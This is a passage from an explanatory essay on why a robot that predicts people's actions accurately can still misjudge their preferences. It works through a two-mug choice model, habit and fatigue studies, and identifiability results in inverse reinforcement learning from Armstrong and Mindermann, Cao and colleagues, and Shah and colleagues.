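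The study was small, and its statistical tests appear to treat each person's four tasks as independent data points, which would make the results look more certain than they are. With only four styles to choose from, participants may not have seen the one they wanted most. The simulator didn't move, so they may have misjudged the simulated speed. People who like a style may also be inclined to believe it is theirs, which may partly explain the correlation of 0.86.

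Even so, a code that perfectly reproduced these participants' driving would have given many of them a ride they liked less than another on offer. Their driving also reflected how well they could handle the simulator. Participants with a year or less of driving experience could not use it properly, and one person in the pilot study stopped at an intersection only because they braked too early.

A larger survey found a similar preference for caution. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021) describes how Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to behave. Most wanted a car that drove less aggressively than they did. The exception was people who trusted or somewhat trusted artificial intelligence and self-driving cars, who wanted a car that drove like them. Their aggressiveness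 scores for their own driving and for the car did not differ significantly, though this doesn't prove that the two were the same.

How people drive is still useful evidence of what they want. Male respondents reported driving more aggressively than female respondents did, and they also expected a slightly more aggressive car. A designer might therefore start from a person's own driving style and make it somewhat more cautious.

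The survey relied on people's descriptions of their own driving, which may have been inaccurate if the respondents were like the simulator participants. The trusting group's answers fit the finding that people like the style they believe to be their own. The other respondents' answers fit it less well, because they wanted a car that drove more cautiously than they said they did.

### What it takes to represent a preference

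Even if a designer has decided which kind of preference matters, it is not obvious when a latent code represents it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for deciding whether a network's internal numbers represent a property:

- The numbers carry information about the property.
- The network uses that information to perform its task.
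- The numbers could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding developed these criteria for networks that process language. She treats such a network as an encoder followed by a decoder, so the criteria are easy to apply to a robot's partner code. She sees them as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

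The test for information is to train a probe, a simple model that tries to read the property out of the numbers, and to check it on examples it has not seen. If W is what a person wants and z is the code, the information that the code carries is

I(W; z) = H(W) − H(W | z),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. The formula gives the amount by which knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the want.

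A code can pass this test without containing much. Suppose that 100 of 200 people usually take the low mug and the other 100 take the high one. Everyone who takes the high mug likes it better. Of those who take the low mug, 70 like it better and 30 like the high mug but find the shelf hard to reach. If the code records only which mug each person usually takes, a probe could use it to correctly predict the favourite mug of 170 people, or 85%, compared with 65% for guessing "high" every time. The code would remove 0.49 of the 0.93 bits of uncertainty about people's favourites.

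To test whether a network uses information about a property, Harding proposes removing that information and leaving everything else in the numbers as it was. If the network uses the information, it should then do worse in a way that makes sense for that property. One of her examples is a language model continuing the phrase "the man with the children", which gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model uses the information that the subject is singular, removing it should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence that the model uses this information.

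If the robot that fetches mugs uses information about a person's favourite, removing that information from the code should make it about equally likely to bring either mug. If the robot only moves more slowly, the change has probably disturbed something else. A robot that only keeps out of the person's way should behave as before, as long as the code still shows where the person will reach. The same code could therefore represent a person's favourite mug when the first robot uses it but not when the second does.

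The code for the 200 people has only one entry, so the test cannot remove information about a person's favourite mug while keeping information about the mug they usually take. Harding accepts that when two properties are correlated, it may be indeterminate which one a network represents. It can help to run the test on people whose favourite mug differs from the one they usually take, such as the 30 who take the low mug but like the high one.

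These 30 people also show how a code could be wrong. Harding's test for misrepresentation is to correct the numbers and see whether the network does better. For any of the 30, changing the entry from "low" to "high" makes the fetching robot bring the mug they like, so the original entry misrepresented their favourite. When the task is instead to predict what the person will do next, the same change makes the network do worse, because it now predicts a stretch that the person usually avoids. The original entry was therefore not a misrepresentation for the prediction task.

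*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this criterion out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. It also objects that tying the criteria to a particular task makes them less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the criterion as redundant for identifying beliefs. It seems worth keeping for a partner code, because the designer then has to say what would count as an error. A car that copied the simulator participants' driving exactly would make no errors if judged by how they drive, but it would get at least one task wrong for nine of the 15 if judged by the ride they rated highest.

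## How goals, skill, habit, fatigue and attention shape the same action

Liking, skill, habit, fatigue and attention could each explain why the person at the cupboard took the low mug on eight of ten visits. A single model of the choice shows where each cause has its effect.

### A model of the choice between two mugs

Suppose the person always notices the low mug, and any habit they have at this cupboard is a habit of taking that mug. The probability that they take it is then

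P(low) = h + (1 − h)[(1 − q) + q·σ(β(u_low − c_low − u_high + c_high))].

With probability h, the person acts from habit and takes the low mug without comparing it with anything. Otherwise, they notice the high mug with probability q. If they don't notice it, they take the low one because it's the only mug they see.

If the person does notice both mugs, they compare their net values, u − c, where u is how much they like having each mug and c is the effort of getting it. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the difference in net value into the probability of choosing the low mug. This probability is one half when the net values are equal and approaches 1 as the low mug's advantage grows. β measures how consistently the person chooses. At β = 0 they are equally likely to take either mug, and at a very large β they almost always take the one with the higher net value.

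The probability of taking the high mug has a simpler form:

P(high) = (1 − h) · q · σ(β(u_high − c_high − u_low + c_low)).

The person takes the high mug only if they aren't acting out of habit, they notice the mug, and they judge it the better option. If any one of these conditions is very unlikely to hold, they will almost certainly leave the mug on its shelf, however much they like it.

A goal is an outcome that someone acts to bring about, such as having a particular mug, and u measures how much they like that outcome. Skill is what a person can do, how reliably, and with how much effort. It sets the usual level of c, which is infinite for a shelf the person cannot reach at all. Fatigue temporarily raises c by making actions take more effort or produce more errors, and rest reverses it. Habit is a tendency to repeat an action in a familiar setting even when the person no longer wants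 its outcome. Attention determines which options and events a person notices when choosing.

The speeds in this table are rough.

| Cause | Term | What changes it | How fast | What a fetching robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | u | Having had enough, new experiences | Minutes to years | Bring the mug the person likes |
| Skill | c | Practice, injury, recovery, equipment | Often weeks or months, but at once with an injury or a new tool | Take over the difficult reach |
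| Fatigue | c, for a while | Work and rest | Minutes to hours | Help until the person has recovered |
| Habit | h | Repetition in a stable setting | Weeks to months to form | Check before copying the routine |
| Attention | q | Clutter, distraction, someone pointing | Seconds | Point out the high mug |

### How observers separate liking from ability

People make a similar comparison when they explain one another's choices. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that even young children assume that others act to gain the most reward for the least cost. In this model, the probability that someone chooses a plan is proportional to exp(U/κ), where U is the plan's reward minus its cost and κ is the amount of noise in the choice. For two plans, this becomes the logistic comparison above, with β = 1/κ.

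An observer can then work backwards from actions to costs C and rewards R, using Bayes' rule:

p(C, R | actions) ∝ p(actions | C, R) · p(C, R).

An explanation gains support if it would have made the observed actions likely, and if it was plausible to begin with.

One of their experiments resembles the cupboard example. Children met a puppet who liked crackers more than cookies and another who liked both equally. The experimenters put the cookies on a low box and the crackers on a high box, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children chose the one who preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb. The other puppet had no reason to climb, so its choice was not evidence of whether it could climb.

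In a companion experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet take crackers when both snacks were equally far away, and cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet took each snack once, but the children worked out that it preferred crackers.

The children could separate liking from ability because they knew either what the puppets liked or how far away the snacks were. The robot at the cupboard may not know how much the person likes each mug or how hard they find the stretch. Still, like the long detours in the gridworlds, the two visits on which the person stretched for the high mug may be better evidence of what they like than the other eight, unless the person chooses so inconsistently that those two visits were chance.

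This is a theory of how people interpret behaviour, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues note that people don't always behave that way. They also set aside habits, reflexes and accidents. Their observers first assume that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and look for other explanations only if that fails. This could mislead them about the patient who stretches for the exercise, because they would probably conclude that the patient loves the high mug when in fact c_high may be negative.

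### Skill, slips and the robot's own help

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) describes a household robot whose partner keeps avoiding part of the home. This could be a deliberate strategy, or the partner may be unable to do the work there. In the paper's account, capabilities determine which actions are possible, and preferences help explain which of those the partner chooses. The robot should find another task for a partner who can't do the current one, but a partner who dislikes it might still agree to do it.

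Skill also affects whether an action comes out as intended, and the choice model has no term for this. If a person ends up with the wrong mug with probability e, the robot sees them take the low one with probability

(1 − e) · P(low) + e · (1 − P(low)).

In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) measured slips of this kind. Ten people steered a simulated robot with a sip-and-puff interface, a straw that is often the only control available to people with severe motor impairments. Hard and soft sips and puffs give four different commands, so a puff of the wrong strength sends a command the user didn't intend.

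The researchers measured two sources of error separately for each person. To find out how well people remembered the controls, they showed them a picture of a movement and asked for the matching sip or puff. To find out how well people could produce each command, they displayed an instruction such as "Soft Puff" and recorded what the interface registered. During the navigation task, the system combined these measurements with knowledge of the route to work out what the user was trying to do:

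p(a | m) ∝ p(a) · Σᵢ p(m | i) · p(i | a).

Here a is the movement the person wants, i is the sip or puff they mean to make, and m is what the interface measures. The last two factors describe the person's slips and their memory of the controls. When the system was confident that a command was unintended, it blocked the command or replaced it with the one it had inferred. This help significantly reduced completion time, workload and frustration.

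The method depends on knowing what people intend. The researchers told participants which command to give during the tests and which path to follow during the task, but at the cupboard the robot also has to infer the intention. A record of unintended commands also mixes several causes, which Gopinath and colleagues note can include fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw.

The robot can also change a person's measured skill. *Human Sensorimotor Model Adaptation to Account for Robot Accuracy and Speed Augmentation* (2026) reports an experiment that used Fitts's law, which predicts the duration of an aimed movement as a + b · ID. ID is the movement's difficulty, which is higher for more distant or narrower targets. One participant did 15 trials with a robot that sped up their movements and 15 without the speed-up. With the speed-up, a fell from 0.41 to 0.24 and b from 0.36 to 0.18. The predicted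 time for a movement of average difficulty fell from 1.30 to 0.70 seconds.

Data from one participant can't show how large this effect usually is. But the participant's ability presumably didn't double between conditions, so the fitted numbers reflect both the person and the robot. A robot that estimates how hard someone finds a reach while helping them may underestimate the effort they need without help.

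### Fatigue comes and goes

The robot in *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation* starts by following a person's lead and gradually learns the movements the task requires, while monitoring the person's fatigue. When fatigue reaches a preset level, the robot takes over the physically demanding parts so that the person can recover, but the aim of the task stays the same.

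Fatigue can be limited to certain muscles. In *A selective muscle fatigue management approach to ergonomic human-robot co-manipulation*, Peternel, Fang and colleagues (2019) estimate fatigue in each muscle as the person works. Their system uses machine learning to estimate muscle forces from the arm's posture and the force at its end, then feeds these estimates into a fatigue model.

At the cupboard, only the difference between c_high and c_low affects the choice. If the person's legs are tired from walking to the kitchen, getting either mug takes the same amount of extra effort, so the difference doesn't change. A tired shoulder adds much more effort to reaching the high mug. The person may then start taking the low mug, even though they like each mug as much as before.

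Fatigue and lack of skill can look the same on a single visit. A robot can tell them apart over several visits because rest reverses fatigue. If it averages all ten visits, it loses this evidence and may keep fetching things for someone who only needed help in the evenings.

### Do people form habits in the laboratory?

A habit can keep an action going after the person has stopped wanting its outcome. Psychologists test for this with outcome devaluation. Someone learns to do something for a reward, and the experimenter then makes the reward less attractive. In the final test, the person can act again but receives no reward, so they can't learn anything new from the results. Someone acting for the reward should now do less, so the experimenter counts the action as a habit if the person carries on as before.

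In terms of the cupboard, the experimenter lowers u_low until the person no longer wants the low mug at all. For someone who chooses consistently, the logistic term then falls to almost zero, leaving

P(low) ≈ h + (1 − h)(1 − q).

If the person has noticed the high mug (q = 1), only h remains. If they might have missed it, what looks like a habit in this test may be an oversight.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less often for food they no longer want, but after extensive training they keep pressing. *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) reported the same change in people. Its 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterward, while the three-day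 group kept pressing.

Other researchers have struggled to repeat this result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to create habits through long practice. Two of them followed Tricomi and colleagues' procedure closely. In one of these, with 64 participants, the one-day group pressed an average of 1,897 times during training and the three-day group 8,642 times. Both groups later cut back on the unwanted snack by a similar amount, and a statistical comparison favoured no effect of training by a factor of about four.

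The other attempt, with 51 participants, had much the same result, but the three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". Apparently, an action can feel automatic and still depend on what the person wants.

Two later replications also found that extra training made no difference, but most participants in both groups kept pressing for the unwanted snack. The researchers drew a different conclusion, that the task may have created habits within a single day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps because they planned to eat it later, for instance, or had stopped eating before they were full.

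To rule this out, they replaced the snacks with money, so that participants lost money when they responded for the devalued outcome. Most of the 107 students they analysed adjusted their behaviour, and the amount of training again had no effect. Those who kept responding were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies, they also found more habit-like behaviour where the devaluation had worked less well. Some of the behaviour that seemed to show a high h therefore probably occurred because u had never fallen.

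A second standard test reverses the link between action and reward, so that acting prevents the reward. It has been no better at detecting habits, according to *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025).

There is some evidence from outside the laboratory that repetition builds habits. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, gave people a phone game they could play whenever they liked, in which they dug for gold worth real money. On the third or the tenth day, players learned that their warehouse was full, so any more gold they found that day would be worthless, although each visit still had a small cost. The two groups that had played for ten days cut their visits by less than the three-day group did.

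This result depends on the method of analysis. Gera and colleagues also calculated how far each person had adapted, on a scale where 1 meant complete adaptation and values near 0 meant habit. The averages were 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training, which was no real difference. They also had to replace their preregistered statistical model because it fitted the data badly.

They note that everyday habits take weeks to months to form. Ten visits would hardly be enough, but the person may have used this cupboard for years before the robot arrived. If the choice may be a habit, the robot could offer both mugs before it starts delivering the usual one. It shouldn't break the routine without a reason, because habits save people from having to think about where things are.

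### Attention and unfamiliar options

The person's attention can change between visits or while they are standing at the cupboard. When q is close to zero, their recorded choices give almost no evidence of how they would compare the two mugs.

The robot can raise q by pointing to the high shelf. If the person then switches to the high mug, oversight is a good explanation for their earlier choices, though they might also have taken the gesture as a suggestion and followed it out of politeness. If they look at the high mug and still take the low one, oversight no longer explains that choice, but effort or habit might.

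A person can notice an option without knowing what it is like. In another experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, two puppets chose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and one then said "yuck". Four-year-olds correctly judged that this puppet had never seen the fruits before. Similarly, someone who has never drunk from the high mug chooses according to how much they expect to like it. Pointing the mug out won't correct a wrong expectation, but letting them try it might.

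Some systems estimate attentiveness and fatigue separately. Tisnikar and colleagues mention these systems among methods in which a central planner assigns tasks to people and observes whether they succeed. A robot has less control over the evidence it gets when its partner chooses what to do.

### When every cause becomes a reward

Many models have only one term for all these causes. Suppose a robot describes the person's choices with P(low) = σ(r), where r is the extra reward they supposedly get from the low mug. Solving for r gives

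r = ln(P(low) / P(high)).

If a person picks the low mug eight times and the high mug twice, r is ln 4, or about 1.4, whether the person likes the low mug, has difficulty reaching the high one or keeps overlooking the high shelf.

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) deliberately use a single reward function for each partner. They wanted to train an Overcooked agent that could work with people whose habits and tastes don't match the game's scoring. In one kitchen, players can make onion or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away. An earlier method trained its agent only with artificial partners that had learned to maximise the score, and all of them made onion soup. When a partner tried to make tomato soup, the agent spoiled it by adding onions.

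Yu and colleagues gave each training partner a hidden reward function, a weighted sum of events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. They drew the weights at random, trained a partner on each set, and removed partners that behaved too much alike. Their agent then practised with a mixture of these partners and others that played for the game's score.

Any fixed policy can be proved to be a best choice under some hidden reward function. If a partner always does the same thing in a given situation, the function can give a point for that action and nothing for any other. If a partner acts at random, the function can reward every action equally, so that no policy does better than theirs. Both reward functions can be written without knowing what the partner wants. For example, a reward of one point for taking the low mug fits both a person who can't reach the high shelf and a person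 who has never noticed the mug on it.

This is a strength for coordination, because an agent that shares a kitchen with a cook who uses tomatoes needs to stop adding onions, whatever the cook's reasons. With a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the new agent scored 278 points on average, compared with 16 to 23 for three other agents.

Yu and colleagues also tested the agents with 60 people divided among five kitchens. Participants ranked the new agent as the most helpful. In the tomato kitchen, it was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled tomato pot. In another kitchen with several orders, teams with the new agent averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. In two of the three simpler kitchens, where onion soup was the only option, all four agents scored about the same.

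The random rewards served only to produce varied training partners, and the agent never had to recover a person's reward function. If a designer fitted such a reward to a person's behaviour, it would be a mistake to treat the result as what the person wants. Yu and colleagues point out that the same policy can be optimal under many different rewards, which is one reason they had to remove so many similar partners. Their proof also applies only to partners whose policy stays fixed, while real people get tired, learn and respond to the robot.

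A participant who keeps fetching tomatoes may dislike cooking with onions, or may not have noticed that onion soup takes less walking. The same hidden reward for tomatoes would describe both kinds of player, and an agent that brought more tomatoes would coordinate well with either. But the second kind might have preferred to be told that using onions would save them some walking.

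## Why accurate prediction cannot settle the question

A robot can predict someone's actions as well as anyone could and still be wrong about what they want. The argument for this has two premises:

1. Predictive fit depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to a person's actions.
2. Different combinations of wants and other causes can produce the same probabilities.

If both premises are true, predictive fit cannot show which combination is the right one.

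The first premise follows from the way researchers score predictions. One example is log loss, the score that Rabinowitz and colleagues used for the ToMnet. If a person takes each action a with true probability p(a), and the model gives it probability m(a), the expected loss is

−Σ p(a) ln m(a).

This formula does not depend on why the person acted or how the model arrived at its probabilities. The same is true of PALM's squared error. The mugs in the cupboard illustrate the second premise.

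### Five explanations for the low mug

Suppose that a person takes the low mug on 80% of visits in the long run, and that β = 1 in the choice model. They may simply like the low mug better, by ln 4 or about 1.386 points. Or they may like the high mug better by 1 point, but something gets in the way:

- The high mug takes 2.386 points more effort to reach, because of either low skill or fatigue. The low mug's net advantage is then 2.386 − 1 = 1.386, as before.
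- The person notices the high mug on only 27.4% of visits. When they do notice it, they take it with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and 0.274 × 0.731 = 0.2.
- The person acts from habit on 72.6% of visits and compares the mugs on the other 27.4%, which gives the same 0.2.

| Explanation | Mug they like better | Takes low mug now | Expected log loss | Takes low mug with obstacles removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
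| Liking | Low | 80% | 0.500 | 80% |
| Low skill | High | 80% | 0.500 | 27% |
| Fatigue | High | 80% | 0.500 | 27% |
| Attention | High | 80% | 0.500 | 27% |
| Habit | High | 80% | 0.500 | 27% |

The loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. No model of this person can have an expected loss below 0.500, because the remaining error comes from the person's own inconsistency. All five models therefore predict as well as possible, but four of them imply that the person prefers the other mug.

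More visits under the same conditions don't help the robot decide between the models. The models all assign the same probability to any given sequence of choices, so observing those choices doesn't change how likely each model is. A robot that starts out 60% confident that liking explains the choices will still be 60% confident after ten thousand visits.

Inspecting the latent code doesn't help either. The encoder computes the code from the record of what the person did, so if two people produce records with the same probabilities, they also produce codes with the same probabilities, and nobody could tell from the codes which person was which. A richer record, such as one that showed where the person looked or what time it was, might separate them.

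Predictive fit still rules out some explanations. Someone who preferred the high mug by 1 point and faced no obstacle would take the low mug on only 27% of visits. If the person actually takes the low mug on 80% of visits, that model has an expected loss of 1.113, more than twice that of the other models, so the robot could soon reject it.

### Any reward function fits any policy

The match between these numbers is an example of a more general result, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and the planner p is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy, π = p(R), and can predict every action perfectly, but does not see p or R.

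Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

Someone who always takes the low mug might want the high mug, or want both mugs smashed, but have a planner p that makes them take the low mug regardless. Even an observer who predicts their behaviour perfectly cannot rule out any reward function R without assuming something about p.

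The proof uses a very odd planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three such "degenerate" pairs, all of which fit the behaviour perfectly. For the person who always takes the low mug, they are:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: takes the low mug whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing and acts automatically |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the low mug, 0 for the high mug | The person wants to do exactly what they do |
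| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the low mug, 0 for the high mug | The person always does what they least want to do |

The greedy pair uses the same trick as Yu and colleagues' proof about Overcooked partners. The anti-greedy pair corresponds to β = −1 in the choice model, where a person tends to choose the option they like less. Someone who prefers the high mug by 1.386 points then takes the low mug 80% of the time.

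A robot that allows for this ambiguity can guarantee very little. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues: for any policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. With two mugs, the robot can keep its loss to that half, on average, by tossing a coin. If it always brings the low mug, it risks the full loss, because the person may want the high one.

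### Simple explanations are not enough

The obvious reply is that scientists reject odd explanations all the time by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits the person can apply the planner to the reward function and get the policy. This takes very little extra code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
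2. A few lines of code also turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.

Favouring simpler explanations also does not distinguish a want from its opposite. Any planner p has a counterpart −p that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) therefore produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and the two pairs take nearly the same amount of code to write.

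These results assume a reasonable programming language, meaning one in which the basic steps are short. Someone could design a language in which the true account of a person was the single character 0, making that account the simplest. But they would need to know the true account already.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would accept as reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. They don't prove this, and they argue that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem. Their reason for the conjecture is that a reasonable pair has to include a great deal of detail about human bias. For instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods. The effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include its size for each. People also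 disagree about which behaviour is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side.

The main conclusion doesn't depend on whether the conjecture is true, because simplicity can't single out the right explanation either way. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations. If it is false, the reasonable explanation is only as simple as the absurd ones.

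The theory that people always do what they least want fits the data perfectly. No designer would build a robot on it, because of what designers already believe about people. The more practical difficulty is that none of the five explanations for the low mug is absurd.

### Watching people in more situations

A robot could also watch the person in different kitchens, with the mugs on different shelves. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour, have worked out how much this helps.

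Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of ambiguity in inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. The first is a matter of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it doesn't matter which set the agent really has. The second arises because a single environment may never require a choice that would reveal the difference between two reward functions. They prove that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead to outcomes needs only a small number of environments to remove this second ambiguity. The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in all of them.

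Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose better actions more often but not always, like the person in the choice model. They show that for a given policy π in one environment, every function v gives a reward function that fits:

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here λ is the amount of noise in the agent's choices, which corresponds to 1/β, γ is the discount factor, and T is the probability that action a leads from situation s to situation s′. The function v gives the value of being in each situation, and behaviour in a single environment doesn't reveal it. For example, a kitchen with 100 situations and 4 actions in each has 400 unknown rewards. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for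 each situation.

A second environment can supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues prove that if an agent has the same reward function in two environments that differ enough, its behaviour in both determines the rewards up to a constant. Behaviour under two different discount factors can also determine them.

More recent work finds the same limit in a single environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both conclude that behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential". This is, in effect, a bonus that an agent receives on entering a situation and loses on leaving it, so it never affects what the agent does.

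All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent plans. For the mug choice alone, with λ = 1, Cao and colleagues' formula gives all five people the same reward advantage for the low mug, 1.386, as the model with a single reward term did. This net value is correct for the person who likes the low mug and, if the reward is meant to include effort, for the two who find the high mug hard to reach. It is wrong for the person who overlooks the high mug and the person who acts from habit, because both would choose the high mug if they compared the mugs.

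To learn from a second kitchen, the observer has to assume that the person plans in much the same way in both. Without that assumption, a planner that returns whatever the person does in each kitchen fits every reward function, however many kitchens there are. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat irrationality as a third source of ambiguity, which observing many tasks may not resolve.

The standard assumption can still be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that assume people maximise an expected reward. It describes a system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%. Drivers who know the roads and have good reason to save time may fit the assumption fairly well. But a driver who takes the same road every day out of habit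 would look like someone who likes that road.

### Learning how people plan

One possible fix is to have a network learn the planner from data, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. But a model that assumes people overvalue short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a robot using this model might delete the draft to let the student write it again.

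Shah and colleagues needed two assumptions to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The first was that a person plans the same way in similar environments. For the second, they tried assuming either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks.

They tested the idea on simulated agents in 14-by-14 mazes where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning, then used it to infer rewards from the agent's behaviour. They measured how much true reward someone would earn by planning for the inferred rewards, and how often the method predicted the agent's moves after the walls had changed.

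These are the results for the agents that planned optimally:

| Method | Moves predicted | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learn them together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learn the planner first, from tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Use an exact planning model | 25.7% | 98.1% |

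The method that best predicted the agents' moves recovered almost nothing about what they wanted, while the exact model recovered nearly everything despite predicting worst. Shah and colleagues note that high accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good, but this doesn't explain why the exact model predicted so much less accurately than the others.

When the network learned both the planner and the "reward function" with no starting assumption, the numbers in the "reward function" did not have to represent reward. The planner may have learned to use them as something like a latent code, useful for prediction but with no fixed connection to what the agent wanted.

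Learning the planner helped when the researchers added an assumption. Across all 12 kinds of agent, the average share of reward was 89.5% when some rewards were known and 86.4% with the near-optimal start, compared with 79.7% when they assumed a particular kind of random noise and 67.0% when they assumed perfect planning. A wrong assumption could greatly reduce this share, which was only 8.5% when they assumed perfect planning for agents that were rational apart from random noise. None of these experiments involved people, whose true rewards nobody could have checked in this way.

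Newer studies relax the assumption of good planning in other ways, but they still need another assumption in its place. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who performs badly at first and improves with practice. They prove that some methods can infer such a person's rewards under particular assumptions about how the person improves, and that no guarantee is possible in other cases. This approach would suit someone who is gradually learning where the mugs are, but not someone who never notices the high shelf.

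*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, estimating language models' preferences in a repeated game together with lapses, repetition and limited planning, so that uncertainty about one carries over to the others. A low contribution to the group, for example, could come from caring little about the other players or from failing to plan ahead. Applied to the mugs, a method like this could report a range of possible preferences instead of a single wrong answer. The designer would still have to list the possible causes and say how likely each one was before any choices were observed.

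### How people read one another

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem still applies to people, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example is the assumption in Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' theory that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding.

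Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat Alice's hand, but Bob has been betting as if he holds that pair. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and trust his confidence instead. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

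Alice's friends would watch how she plays other hands, especially when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this also relies on normative assumptions. Her friends could also examine how she made her decision, to see whether she worked out the odds or studied Bob. A robot can't examine its partner's decisions this way. Its designers can inspect the latent code in detail, but the code is part of the robot and contains only what the robot could learn from outside the person.

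People may have evidence that a robot lacks, because each person has some access to their own wants as well as their own actions. Their own case resembles the tasks with known rewards in Shah and colleagues' experiment. But it could mislead them about people who are very different from themselves. For example, a healthy observer who has never found a shelf hard to reach could misjudge what someone who does find it hard wants.

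Shared assumptions can be false. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A designer who builds common-sense assumptions into a robot should therefore say what they are, so that others can test them or object.

### Predicting behaviour after a change

Predictive fit is usually measured in situations like those in training. Predicting what someone will do after a deliberate change to the situation is harder, and success is better evidence. Suppose a robot has only seen the person fetch mugs for themselves, and someone then removes every obstacle to getting the high one. The liking model predicts that the person will take the low mug 80% of the time, but if one of the other four explanations is true, the real figure is 27%. In that case, the two models' expected losses were equal before the change, but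 afterward the liking model's rises to 1.237, compared with 0.582 for the correct model.

The original data may not be enough to predict the effect of such a change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show this for an AI system that chooses between two treatments, with blood pressure also affecting the outcome. They construct two models of the system's beliefs that both fit all the observations, then ask what the system would choose if another drug held patients' blood pressure at a fixed level. Under one model, the treatments score 0.2 and 0.8 on average, so the system would choose the second. Under the other, they score 0.8 and 0.4, so it would choose the first.

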